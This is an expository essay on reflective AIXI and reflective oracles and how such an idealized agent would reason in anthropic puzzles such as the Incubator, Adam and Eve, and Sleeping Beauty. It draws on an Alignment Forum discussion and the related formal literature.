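# Reflective AIXI and anthropics: how reflective-oracle agents answer Sleeping Beauty

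## The agent and the puzzle

Reflective AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideally rational agent that can consider worlds containing itself or other agents as capable as itself. It extends AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a formal standard for an agent that learns to act in an unknown environment. Both models assume unlimited computing power, so nobody can run them, but their definitions are exact enough to calculate what such an agent would believe in an unusual situation. Such situations are common in anthropics, the study of how to reason when you do not know which observer you are. Several people may share exactly the same experiences, or one person may go through the same experience twice without remembering the first time. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, the most debated puzzle about repeated experience, a woman wakes without knowing whether it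 is Monday or Tuesday and has to say how likely it is that a coin lands heads.

In 2018 a pseudonymous contributor to the Alignment Forum, a website for technical research on AI alignment, asked what reflective AIXI believes when it cannot tell which observer it is. The post works through two thought experiments by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the Incubator and Adam and Eve. It does not solve Sleeping Beauty, because reflective AIXI by definition has the full record of its past observations, while Beauty's problem depends on a gap in her memory. The author offered 500 dollars for a way around this, and a reader supplied one in the comments.

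### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

AIXI takes its beliefs from Solomonoff induction, a method for predicting the next bit in a string of zeros and ones. Every program that could have produced the string so far counts as a hypothesis, and shorter programs get more weight. Up to a constant factor, the probability of a string x is, in the notation of Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*,

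$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here U is a universal computer, a machine that can run any program; ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits; and x* stands for any output that begins with x. The predictor compares the total weight of the programs that continue x with a 1 against the total weight of those that continue it with a 0. A program that got an earlier bit wrong drops out of the sum, and the rest keep their relative weights. A remaining program has half the weight of one that is a bit shorter, and 1/1024 the weight of one that is ten bits shorter. Program lengths depend on the choice of U, which matters little to a predictor with a long history of data but can matter a good deal in a puzzle whose answer depends on one or two bits.

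AIXI adds actions and rewards. At each step t the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. The programs in the mixture now read the agent's actions and print percepts. With a last step m, AIXI chooses

$$a_t^{*}=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\dots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

For every possible future, the agent adds up the rewards and weights the total by the probability of the percepts that lead there. It then averages over the percepts, which it does not control, and maximises over its actions. The double bar means that the mixture gives probabilities to percepts for a given series of actions, but not to the actions themselves, which come from outside it, much as button presses come from outside a video game.

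This design prevents AIXI from modeling itself. Its hypotheses are worlds that a computer could simulate, and no computer could simulate AIXI. Evaluating the sum exactly requires knowing which programs will produce output and which will run forever without producing any, and no program can determine that in general. AIXI's hypotheses therefore exclude any world that contains an AIXI, including a game against a second AIXI.

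Giving the predictor a halting oracle, an imaginary device that decides whether any ordinary program ever stops, does not solve this problem. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) explains why. The predictor could then evaluate all ordinary programs, but the oracle works only on machines that lack a halting oracle, so the predictor could not evaluate machines like itself. A stronger oracle would cover machines that have a halting oracle, but not a predictor that uses the stronger one.

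Another option is to ignore the difficulty, put actions and percepts into a single string, and apply Solomonoff's formula to the whole string. Wyeth and Hutter analysed this agent, which they called joint AIXI. They took an environment in which each percept repeats the action before it, and proved that for some sequences of actions the predictor never becomes permanently confident of that rule. The proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and it is unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. The result therefore shows a gap in the guarantees, but does not yet show that the agent behaves badly.

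### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle avoids the ladder of ever stronger devices because it answers questions about machines that use the very same oracle. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, gave the first definition. A query consists of a machine M and a number p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may flip coins, and it may call the oracle O in the course of its work. Writing 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the oracle is reflective if for every query

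$$P(M^{O}=1)>p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=1$$
$$P(M^{O}=0)>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=0$$

For a machine that always stops and prints a 0 or a 1, the second line requires a "no" whenever the probability of a 1 is below p. If the probability equals p, neither line applies, and the oracle may answer either way or at random. The oracle has more freedom when a machine may never stop. Suppose M prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must then answer "yes" for any p below 0.3 and "no" for any p above 0.5, but it may answer either way or at random for any p from 0.3 to 0.5.

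The definition avoids contradicting itself because the oracle can randomise. Consider a liar program L that queries the oracle about whether L outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" with probability q, then L outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

If q were below 1/2, L would print 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer "yes", making q equal to 1. If q were above 1/2, L would print 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer "no", making q equal to 0. Both cases are contradictions, so q must be 1/2. L then prints 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. As Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, this holds for every reflective oracle.

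Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one oracle can satisfy such demands for all machines at once. Their proof uses a fixed-point theorem that generalises the one behind Nash equilibrium, the game-theoretic state in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. But there are many such oracles. Suppose the liar program copies the oracle's answer instead of reversing it. If the oracle always answers "yes", the program always prints 1 and the answer is correct. Always answering "no" is just as consistent, and so is answering by a fair coin flip. Fallenstein and colleagues also showed that for any Nash equilibrium of a game with finitely many players and moves and rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the players play that equilibrium. If two drivers must both keep left or both keep right, for example, the oracle in effect determines which side they choose. So what reflective AIXI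 would do may depend on which oracle it uses.

Leike and colleagues gave an algorithm for finding a reflective oracle, which the original existence proof did not provide. The algorithm lists all queries and gives the first k of them provisional answers on a grid of spacing 2^(−k). It checks in finite time whether these answers are consistent so far, then moves on to k + 1, backtracking whenever no consistent extension exists. Each level has only finitely many options, so the backtracking at that level eventually ends and the answers settle. The resulting oracle is limit-computable, which means an ordinary program can print a series of guesses that converge on its answers, although we never know how close the current guess is. A reflective oracle cannot also serve as a halting oracle, because allowing it to randomise removes too much information.

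In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) extended the result from binary outputs to any finite alphabet, with separate sets of symbols for actions and percepts. They also found that some reflective oracles are not limit-computable, so this property depends on which oracle is chosen. If a machine never stops, a reflective oracle exists for every choice of its output probabilities, including uncomputable ones.

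### Building the agent

Leike and colleagues use an oracle, O, to construct reflective AIXI in much the same way as AIXI. They begin with all the machines that may flip coins and call O, and treat each as a possible environment. Some of these machines print nothing on some inputs, so their probabilities do not add up to one. The oracle can complete them. Its answers about p = 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the first answer, and so on, determine a definite probability for the next bit without anyone running the machine. Like AIXI, the agent weights each completed environment by 2 to the power of minus its description length and updates on what it sees. The decisive difference is that a machine with access to O can compute the weighted mixture, so the predictor belongs to the class of machines it predicts.

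The choice of action also goes through the oracle. Take an agent with two actions, α and β, whose expected values V(α) and V(β) lie between 0 and 1. Build a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1}{2}$$

and ask the oracle whether this exceeds 1/2. If α is worth 0.7 and β is worth 0.4, the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.65, the oracle has to answer "yes", and the agent takes α. If the two are worth the same, the oracle may randomise, and so the agent may too. The whole agent is thus one more machine with access to O, and a world that contains it, or contains ten of it, is an ordinary hypothesis.

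This changes what the agent can learn. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor imagine an environment that runs the predictor and then outputs whichever bit the predictor assigns a lower probability. Ordinary Solomonoff induction has no hypothesis for this environment, which is another form of the liar program. The reflective version converges on the right prediction, a probability of 1/2 for each bit. When several reflective agents know the game they are playing, they play a Nash equilibrium.

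The guarantee weakens when the agents have to learn the game. Leike and colleagues describe two reflective Bayesian agents that repeatedly play matching pennies, a game that one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each agent starts with a strong prior belief that departing from a fixed pattern of play will bring zero reward forever, so it never tests that belief. One always shows heads, and the other repeats heads, heads, tails. The second agent wins two rounds in three indefinitely, which is far from equilibrium, even though both priors contain a grain of truth.

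*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the fullest statement of the original complaint against AIXI. It calls AIXI dualistic because AIXI stands outside its environment, is larger than it, and is made of a more powerful sort of stuff. A real agent sits inside the world, has no clean input and output channels, and is smaller than its surroundings. It can reason about itself and improve itself, and it is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. Reflective oracles address the part of this complaint about self-reference. They let an agent treat other agents as ordinary parts of the environment and have an accurate model of a world that contains the model.

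Reflective oracles leave several problems unsolved. Demski and Garrabrant note that agents with reflective oracles still need unlimited processing power and still know every logical consequence of their beliefs, which is impossible for an agent smaller than its world. Wyeth and Hutter think reflective AIXI is underappreciated, but they consider this its serious limitation and add that it leaves unclear how the agent would regard improvements to its own reasoning. All the agents in a world must also consult the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues concede is hard to justify, except perhaps for an agent predicting itself or for members of a common culture. According to jessicata (2015), in *Forum Digest*, reflective oracles are a useful model but not a complete solution to naturalized induction, the problem of predicting a world that contains the predictor.

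Of the features that reflective AIXI keeps from AIXI, the input channel matters most for anthropics. The agent receives one stream of data, and a hypothesis has to account for that stream. A simulated universe doesn't determine what data the agent receives, so the hypothesis also needs a rule that picks out a place in the universe and translates what happens there into observations. Demski and Garrabrant call this a "bridging hypothesis"; this report calls it a "bridging rule". They also observe that the agent has no well-defined input channel if its environment is large enough to contain copies of it, and they list reasoning about one's copies among the open problems. In a world with two identical observers, a bridging rule has to pick one of them, and specifying which one may take extra bits of program, called location bits. Each bit halves the hypothesis's weight, so the agent assigns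 probabilities to which observer it is, even if nobody intended it to.

### Sleeping Beauty

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers explain the plan to Beauty on Sunday and put her to sleep. They wake her on Monday, talk to her briefly, put her back to sleep and erase her memory of the day. They then toss a fair coin. If it lands tails, they wake her again on Tuesday for an identical conversation; if it lands heads, she sleeps through Tuesday. Each time she wakes, Beauty knows the plan but cannot tell which day it is. The puzzle is what probability she should then give to heads.

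The philosophers Adam Elga (2000) and David Lewis (2001) gave the two classic answers, which divide Beauty's belief on waking as follows.

| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elga (thirder) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Lewis (halfer) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Elga first argues that Beauty should think the two awakenings under tails equally likely, because they feel the same and belong to the same world. He then argues that if she learned it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, because she would be considering a fair coin toss that hadn't happened yet. The only distribution that meets both conditions gives heads a probability of 1/3.

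Lewis started from Sunday, when Beauty's probability for heads was 1/2. She knew then that she would wake up at least once, so she learns nothing relevant to the coin by waking, and her probability should stay at 1/2. Once she learns that it is Monday, she has to discard the probability of 1/4 that she gave to Tuesday. Her probability for heads then rises to 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3, even though the coin is fair and has not yet been tossed. Some halfers, called double halfers, reject this last step and keep the probability at 1/2 even after Beauty learns the day.

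The dispute is still going on. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, counts thirders as the majority among published positions, but the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defended Lewis's answer as recently as 2025, and Ackermans's own paper is a new attempt to refute it. Suppose that Beauty has a lucid dream early on both mornings, whatever the coin does. While she dreams, she has learned nothing about the coin, so by Lewis's own principle she gives heads 1/2. Part of that half must go to the possibility that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads, which leaves some amount x, less than 1/2, for heads and Monday. Then the researchers wake her, which rules out heads and Tuesday. Her new probability for heads is

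$$\frac{x}{x+\tfrac12}$$

and this is below 1/2 for every x below 1/2. If the dreaming Beauty considers the two days equally likely and independent of the coin, x is 1/4 and the result is exactly 1/3.

In the argument, Beauty has a moment when all four combinations of day and coin are open, so waking can eliminate one. A halfer can accept every step and still reply that the original Beauty has no such moment, because she is already awake when she has her first thought after Sunday. Ackermans answers that a dream should not make this difference if evidence alone determines what one may believe. That seems right as far as it goes, but the dispute is then about a general thesis about evidence, which is easier to contest than a calculation with four cells.

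### Rules for belief and rules for choice

Lewis's and Elga's answers are instances of two general rules. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) keeps each world's probability and divides it among the observers in that world that you might be. If each awakening counts as an observer, SSA leaves heads at 1/2 and splits the other half between the two tails awakenings, which gives Lewis's row. The self-indication assumption (SIA) also multiplies each world's probability by its number of such observers. Tails has two awakenings, so it counts double and heads falls to 1/3, which gives Elga's row.

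What Beauty should do depends on her decision theory as well as her beliefs, so two agents with the same probabilities may choose differently. Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it causes, while evidential decision theory (EDT) judges it by what the agent would expect on learning that it had acted that way. The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an agent. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A CDT agent defects because its choice has no influence on the copy, whereas an EDT agent cooperates because its cooperation is strong evidence that the copy is cooperating too.

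Reflective AIXI, as originally designed, is a causal reasoner. It evaluates an action by considering what would happen if its own output were different while everything else in the world, including its exact copies, went on as before. Reflective oracles don't require this design. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses them to build an agent that predicts its own actions together with its percepts, so that each action it considers can carry information about the rest of the world. This agent reasons evidentially and can cooperate with its twin. Its prior favors this, because a universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents. When the coin lands tails, Beauty is in something like the twins' position, with her Tuesday self as the other player. Whether a bookmaker can lead her into a certain loss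 depends on her decision rule as well as on her probability for heads.

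## Two puzzles without memory loss: the Incubator, and Adam and Eve

The 2018 post begins with two of Bostrom's puzzles where nobody forgets anything, so the agent's perfect memory is no obstacle. The agent may still be unsure who it is or how many other people there will be, and specifying each possible answer takes some number of bits in a program.

### The Incubator

A machine in an otherwise empty world tosses a fair coin. On tails it creates one room containing a black-bearded man. On heads it creates two rooms, one containing a black-bearded man and the other a white-bearded one. The rooms are dark, so the men cannot see their beards, but they know how the machine works. You find yourself in one of the rooms and have to say how likely tails is. Then the lights come on, you see that your beard is black, and you have to answer again.

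Suppose a program needs K bits to simulate the machine and its rooms, and one more bit to fix the coin. On tails, only one man could be the source of the agent's data, so K + 1 bits are enough. On heads, the program needs another bit to specify which of the two men is the source.

| Hypothesis | Length in bits | Probability in the dark | Probability after seeing a black beard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails, black beard | K + 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
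| Heads, black beard | K + 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, white beard | K + 2 | 1/4 | 0 |

K lowers all three weights by the same factor, so it cancels. When the lights come on, the program that reads its data from the white-bearded man has made a wrong prediction and is eliminated. The other two keep their weights, which are in the ratio two to one. This gives 50% before the lights come on and 67% after, which matches the post's answers.

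Bostrom's chapter *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* compares three ways of answering. The naive one gives tails 1/2 both in the dark and in the light, because the coin is fair. But a white beard would have proved heads, so a black beard must be some evidence for tails, and the answer has to change when the light comes on. SSA gives tails 1/2 in the dark and 2/3 in the light, as the agent does. SIA doubles the weight of heads because that world has two men, which gives tails 1/3 in the dark and 1/2 in the light.

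The agent agrees with SSA because location bits cancel the number of copies. Take a world with 2^50 observers who all have the agent's data. It offers 2^50 hypotheses about which observer the agent is, which looks like a huge advantage over a world with one. But each hypothesis needs a 50-bit address, and the address multiplies its weight by 2^(−50). Together they weigh

$$2^{50}\times 2^{-50}=1$$

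times as much as one hypothesis with no address. Addresses of unequal length cannot push the total above 1 either, provided that no address is the beginning of another, so that a program can tell where each one ends. (This is Kraft's inequality, a standard result in coding theory.) Under SIA a world can gain weight without limit by filling up with copies. Here it cannot.

In a puzzle this small, though, one bit decides the answer. Say that each man in the heads world takes c bits more to locate than the lone man in the tails world. In the dark, the probability of tails is then

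$$\frac{1}{1+2^{\,1-c}}$$

This equals SSA's 1/2 when c = 1 and SIA's 1/3 when c = 0. When c = 2 it equals 2/3, which neither rule gives. The post's author assumes c = 1 and admits having no proof for assumptions of this kind. A different universal computer could easily add or remove a bit, so the match with SSA depends on a convention about addresses, though a natural one.

Even with that convention, the agent differs from textbook SSA, which divides a world's probability equally among its observers. The agent gives more weight to observers whose location is easy to describe. In a row of 1,024 identical rooms, a typical room needs a ten-bit address, but "the first room" might need only four bits, which would give the observer inside 64 times the typical weight. Places without observers also count if some function can extract the right data from them. A contrived enough function could turn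 the scratches on a rock into the agent's exact observations, but such a function is very long, so the hypothesis has almost no weight.

Hutter proposed this way of counting before anyone defined a reflective oracle. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) calls it observer localisation. It addresses the problem that a theory describing a vast number of universes predicts nothing in particular. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) summarises Hutter's remedy, which is to add the length of the theory to the length of the instructions for finding the observer, and choose the theory with the smallest sum.

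The other departure concerns the reference class, the set of observers you treat yourself as a random member of. According to the post, the agent's class contains only the places that receive exactly its own string of observations. Taken literally as a version of SSA, this rule gives the wrong probability of tails once the lights are on. *Observation Selection Theory*, a later chapter of Bostrom's book, develops almost the same rule. It puts the man who knows his beard is black in a reference class of his own. Both worlds contain one such man, so seeing the beard favors neither, and the probability of tails stays at 1/2.

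The agent answers 2/3 because it assigns a weight to every address in advance and then deletes the addresses that don't match its data. It does not transfer the white-bearded man's weight to the other man in his world. So the agent rules out an observer with different data, but his existence has already reduced the weight of the remaining observers in his world.

This affects what the post can conclude about the Doomsday argument, according to which humanity will probably end soon because we are early among all the humans who may ever live. The post argues that it will matter little to reflective AIXI, partly because a well-informed agent usually has no duplicates. But the man in the lit room has no duplicate either, and his probabilities still shift towards the smaller world. The post's second reason is better. If an agent has learned a great deal about the actual risks of extinction, its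 probabilities will depend far more on that evidence than on its starting weights.

### The serpent's argument

In the second puzzle, Adam and Eve are the first two humans. They know that if they have sex and Eve conceives, they will have billions of descendants who live in misery. A serpent assures them that Eve will almost certainly not conceive. It argues that if she does, they will have been the first two of billions of people, which is extraordinarily unlikely, whereas if she does not, they were certain to be the first two because nobody else will ever exist.

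Bostrom, in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, writes this out with Bayes' theorem. The chance of conceiving is about 1/2 on ordinary medical grounds. Under SSA, the chance of being among the first two, given that more than two billion people will live, is below 10^(−9). The probability of a child, given that one is among the first two, is therefore less than

$$\frac{10^{-9}\times 0.5}{10^{-9}\times 0.5+1\times 0.5}\approx 10^{-9}$$

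Bostrom finds the result strange but accepts that it follows from SSA, if the reference class contains every human who will ever live.

Now let Eve be a reflective AIXI that has seen enough of the garden to know who she is. Only two hypotheses remain, one in which she is fertile and one in which she is not. Each needs K bits for the world, one bit for her fertility and L bits for her place in the world. Their lengths are equal, so each has probability 1/2. If the act is worth +1 and creating billions of suffering people is worth −10, acting has an expected value of

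$$1-\frac{10}{2}=-4$$

and abstaining has a value of 0. Eve abstains.

The serpent's argument fails because it assumes that being Eve becomes less likely as the number of her descendants grows. Under SSA, Eve's share of her world's probability does shrink with every birth. But the agent's weight for being Eve depends on the number of bits needed to specify her location, and a program that picks out the first woman in the garden does not get longer when billions of people come after her.

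This convention differs from the one in the Incubator, where specifying the black-bearded man took an extra bit once there was a second man. If Eve's address grew with the population that way, it would be about 30 bits longer in a world of two billion people than in a world of two, and the serpent would be right. Conversely, if "the first room" specifies the black-bearded man in the same number of bits in both worlds, then seeing a black beard leaves the probability of tails at 1/2. Each convention is reasonable for its own puzzle, but the post does not explain why they should differ, and the same choice arises again when Beauty wakes.

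Bostrom has two more stories on the same theme. In Lazy Adam, the couple firmly intend to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave, which has a one in ten thousand chance of happening on any given morning. SSA applies a penalty of 10^(−9) to the world without a deer because it contains billions of people. The odds in favor of a deer become about 100,000 to 1, so Adam no longer needs to hunt. In Eve's Card Trick, Adam has already shuffled a deck, and the couple intend to have a child unless the top card is the queen of spades. They therefore seem to choose the top card after the shuffle.

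Bostrom denies that this would give Adam magical powers. He says Adam's intention would only be evidence of a deer, as a falling barometer is evidence of rain, and if Adam tried the scheme he would almost certainly find that he was wrong. For reflective AIXI, the intention isn't even evidence if Adam's address has the same length with or without descendants. The probability of a deer then stays at one in ten thousand, and that of the queen of spades at one in 52.

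### When Eve might be a descendant

The problem changes if the descendants have exactly the same observations as Eve up to the moment of choice. The agent must then consider that it may be one of the descendants suffering because of a decision Eve made long ago. Suppose everybody gets +1 for the act and −10 for discovering afterwards either that they created the suffering billions or that they are among them. Let fertile Eve and infertile Eve each have weight 1, and let m be the descendants' total weight if Eve acts.

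| Who the agent is | Weight | Value of acting | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eve, fertile | 1 | −9 | 0 |
| Eve, infertile | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| A descendant | m | −9 | −10 |

Multiplying values by weights gives −8 − 9m for acting and −10m for abstaining, so acting is better if m is greater than 8. The agent gets the +1 whoever it is, but its act causes the loss of 10 only if it is fertile Eve. A descendant loses 10 whatever it does, so it is better off taking the +1.

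The post puts the threshold at a chance of about 1/10 of being Eve, which is correct only for fertile Eve. At m = 8 the weights are 1, 1 and 8, so the chance of being fertile Eve is 1/10 and the chance of being Eve at all is 1/5. The post also estimates that each descendant's address is about 30 bits longer than Eve's at the threshold. This is correct for eight billion descendants, but the difference is about 27 bits for one billion.

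The agent's beliefs here no longer match SSA. The fertile world has a total weight of 1 + m, and the infertile world has a weight of 1. At m = 8, the agent gives the fertile world a probability of 9/10, whereas SSA would leave it at 1/2. SIA would give it a much higher probability than the agent does, because SIA counts every descendant as heavily as Eve, which makes m about a billion. The post's summary, that reflective AIXI seems to follow SSA, fits its Incubator calculation better than this one.

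So far Eve acts. If she would abstain, the descendants do not exist unless something overrides her choice, and a program that simulates the world and then replaces Eve's decision at that point is longer. The post calls the extra length S, for "surgery". The descendants' total therefore falls from m to m/2^S. With m = 80 and S = 10, it falls from 80 to about 0.08, with these results:

| What Eve would do | Chance of being fertile Eve | Expected value of acting | Expected value of abstaining |
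|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.2% | −8.9 | −9.8 |
| Abstain | 48% | −4.2 | −0.4 |

If Eve would act, the agent is probably a descendant, and acting is best. If she would abstain, the agent is almost certainly Eve, and abstaining is best. Eve and her descendants have the same data, so they all ask the oracle whether the machine that compares the two options outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. After rescaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, that probability is 0.54 if Eve acts and 0.33 if she abstains. Either answer is therefore correct if the oracle gives it, because "yes" makes Eve act and "no" makes her abstain.

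A third kind of oracle randomises so that Eve acts about one time in ten. The descendants' weight is then 8, and the two options are equally good.

Eve does worse if the oracle answers "yes", because she gets −4 on average instead of 0, and half the time billions of people suffer as well. But the agent cannot avoid this outcome by reasoning, because it evaluates its own choice while holding Eve's fixed. With S = 10, acting and abstaining are both self-consistent for any m between 8 and 8,192, and which one occurs depends on the choice of oracle.

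### Whether an act costs bits

The post draws a broader conclusion: an agent's choice changes how complex it is to specify certain universes, and reflective AIXI overlooks this side effect when it decides. A later commenter, who was doing a PhD on related questions, doubted that reflective AIXI takes the complexity of its own counterfactual acts into account at all. The definition given by Leike and colleagues supports the commenter. After a history of actions a and percepts e, the weight of an environment ν is

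$$w(\nu\mid \text{history})=w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(e_{<t}\mid a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t}\mid a_{<t})}$$

The actions appear only as conditions, to the right of the bar. An environment's weight rises or falls with how well it predicts percepts, and its starting weight w(ν) depends on the length of its program, which no action can change. There is therefore no extra penalty for acting out of character.

But S applies only to hypotheses in which the agent is a descendant and Eve is somebody else, so it does not penalize the agent's own act. Leike and colleagues build other agents' policies into the environment that each agent faces, so a descendant's program has to produce Eve's decision along with the rest of the world. A program that queries the oracle for Eve's decision has the same length whatever the answer is. But if the answer is "no", this program produces a world without descendants, and a world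 with descendants requires a different program. The objection therefore does not remove S, nor does it affect the earlier value of −4, which did not depend on S.

The commenter accepted that the post might be about other agents, but thought that reasoning about them was much more complicated than the post implied and probably depended on the oracle. The size of S is also uncertain, because a program can produce descendants without overriding Eve's decision. It could instead contain a simpler Eve, who is not a reflective AIXI and just acts, and this might take very few extra bits or none. With m = 80, abstaining is self-consistent only if S is more than about 3.3 bits. At S = 3, the descendants still have a weight of 10, and acting is best whatever Eve would do. Several self-consistent choices are possible, but whether this Eve has them depends on program lengths that nobody has calculated.

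Some related agents do need bits to encode their own acts. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, describes a "self-reflective AIXI" that predicts its actions and percepts as a single sequence, so an uncharacteristic act makes its history less probable. This doesn't make the agent avoid such acts, because it evaluates each act conditional on having taken it, which divides out the act's own improbability. The act still affects the evaluation through the information it carries about the rest of the world.

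If the agent's choice is strong evidence of Eve's, the agent compares −8.9 if both act with −0.4 if both abstain, so it abstains. Wyeth expects such effects in games between copies but had not yet studied them, and thinks they would probably require a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle.

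## Sleeping Beauty: what the agent believes on waking

### Fitting amnesia into the model

An environment can only add to reflective AIXI's record of the past. If such an agent woke on Tuesday, its record would still contain Monday's conversation, so it would know the day. It could be told through a percept that someone had damaged its memory, but that percept would be one more entry in an intact record. *The Problem with AIXI* makes the related objection that an agent of this type can model its own computations accurately and still not recognise that its hardware can be damaged.

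The author of the 2018 post suspected that a bookmaker could exploit the agent in Sleeping Beauty, and offered the 500 dollars because checking this required a way to represent memory loss. A reader with the username interstice replied with a construction that leaves the agent's definition alone and puts the memory loss into the environment. Let O be the agent's record on Monday night, and let O′ be the same record with everything after Sunday removed. If the coin lands tails, the environment does the following:

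1. It starts a new reflective AIXI with the same reward function and an empty record, and feeds it O′.
2. It runs the new agent in place of the original until the experiment ends, and adds up the new agent's rewards to get a total R.
3. It pays R to the original agent and shuts it down.

AIXI agents differ only in their records and reward functions, so a new agent with the record O′ is in the same state as the original would be after losing its memory of Monday. To create the new agent, the environment has to run an AIXI, which the reflective oracle makes possible. The oracle also lets the new agent suspect that it is a replacement, because its hypotheses include a program that replaces agents in this way.

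The last step is necessary because AIXI maximizes only the rewards that arrive in its own input. Suppose somebody offers the agent one chocolate on Monday in exchange for giving up ten on Tuesday. If the original agent is not given R, it receives nothing after Monday night whatever it decides, so it takes the chocolate, treating the loss of its memory as its own death. If it is given R and expects tails, it values the offer at 1 − 10 = −9, as would a person who expected to forget the day but still be around tomorrow.

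This concern for the future comes from how the environment is set up. As interstice acknowledged, an agent that sees that its memory is about to be overwritten has no obvious reason to favor the hypothesis that it will receive its successor's rewards, unless perhaps it has lost memory before or has watched this happen to others. Charlie Steiner, another participant in the discussion, suggested letting the environment erase parts of the record, but did not work out how such an agent would behave.

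The post's author accepted the construction as an answer to the original question and agreed to pay, but felt something was slightly off. If a magnet scrambles a long memory, a hypothesis that accounts for the scrambled contents may need as many bits as the contents themselves. interstice replied that altering a memory generally requires a constant number of bits plus the complexity of the alteration. A random scramble therefore requires many bits, while "remove everything after Sunday" requires few. But even a simple alteration may require a few bits, which can be enough to change the answer in this puzzle.

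### Finding Beauty in the world

When Beauty wakes, three hypotheses fit her record: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, and tails and Tuesday. Give the first a weight of 1, and let a and b be the weights of tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday relative to it. Then

$$P(\text{heads})=\frac{1}{1+a+b}\qquad\qquad P(\text{heads}\mid\text{Monday})=\frac{1}{1+a}$$

The second formula holds because learning that it is Monday eliminates the Tuesday hypothesis and leaves the other two weights unchanged. Steiner described what these probabilities mean for an agent that only predicts data. If Beauty is about to receive two bits that encode the coin's result and the day, her probability for each case depends on the programs that reproduce her record so far and then print the two bits for that case.

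The bridging rule determines a and b. interstice proposed a rule that searches the simulated world for a copy of Beauty's memories and reads whatever comes next. The search finds one match if the coin landed heads and two if it landed tails, in which case the program needs another bit to choose between them. So a and b are both 1/2, and the probabilities are 1/2 for the heads awakening and 1/4 for each tails awakening.

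Steiner thought probabilities of 0.49 for heads on Monday, 0.49 for tails on Monday and 0.02 for Tuesday more likely. On Monday, heads and tails involve the same stretch of the world and seemingly the same bridging rule, so a should be about 1. Only Tuesday obviously needs a different program, one that leaves Monday out of the record it produces. Steiner's figures are illustrative, but they imply that b is about 0.04, which corresponds to a program about 4.6 bits longer.

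A third rule reads the contents of a memory at a given place and time. A commenter on Steiner's later post, *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher*, compared this rule with searching when someone may have been copied. In a universe containing only one person, a simple search finds that person, and if they are copied, each of the two takes one more bit to specify. In a crowded universe, coordinates may be the shortest description. A copy then adds a second set of coordinates, and the probability of having a copy is 2/3. For Beauty, coordinates make a and b both about 1, provided Tuesday's coordinates take no more bits to write than Monday's.

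| Bridging rule | a | b | Heads on waking | Heads after learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for matching memories | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Follow one stream of input | 1 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 1/2 |
| Read memory at given coordinates | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The top row is Lewis's answer and the bottom row is Elga's. Elga assumes that the two tails awakenings are equally likely, so a = b, and that heads has probability 1/2 on Monday, so a = 1. Lewis assumes that waking leaves the probability of heads at 1/2, so a + b = 1. Double halfers, who keep heads at 1/2 throughout, need a = 1 and b = 0. An agent that updates in the ordinary way can have these values only if it is certain from the start that it is not Tuesday. Steiner's assignment comes close to that.

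Neither side of the exchange had a decisive argument about the rules. A program that searches for Beauty's exact memories has to contain them, so it would be long and get less weight than a program with a short address. interstice's answer therefore needs a vaguer search that still finds both awakenings. Steiner's extra bits make sense for a physical Beauty, because a rule that follows her senses from Sunday onwards has to leave out Monday. They make less sense in interstice's construction, because the Tuesday agent has its own input with exactly the right record, and the program only has to specify which agent's input to read.

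Other attempts to settle the matter also depend on how one counts. *Objective and Subjective Solomonoff Probabilities in Quantum Mechanics* (2018) gets the halfer answer by weighing the two coin outcomes at one bit each, then dividing the tails weight between the two days. *solomonoff induction and sleeping beauty* argues for 1/3 by letting a description start with either the coin or the day and stop as soon as only one awakening fits. "Heads" is then enough for one awakening and "Tuesday" for another, at one bit each. Tails-Monday needs two bits but can be written two ways, "tails, Monday" and "Monday, tails". Two two-bit descriptions together weigh as much as one one-bit description, so all three awakenings have equal weight.

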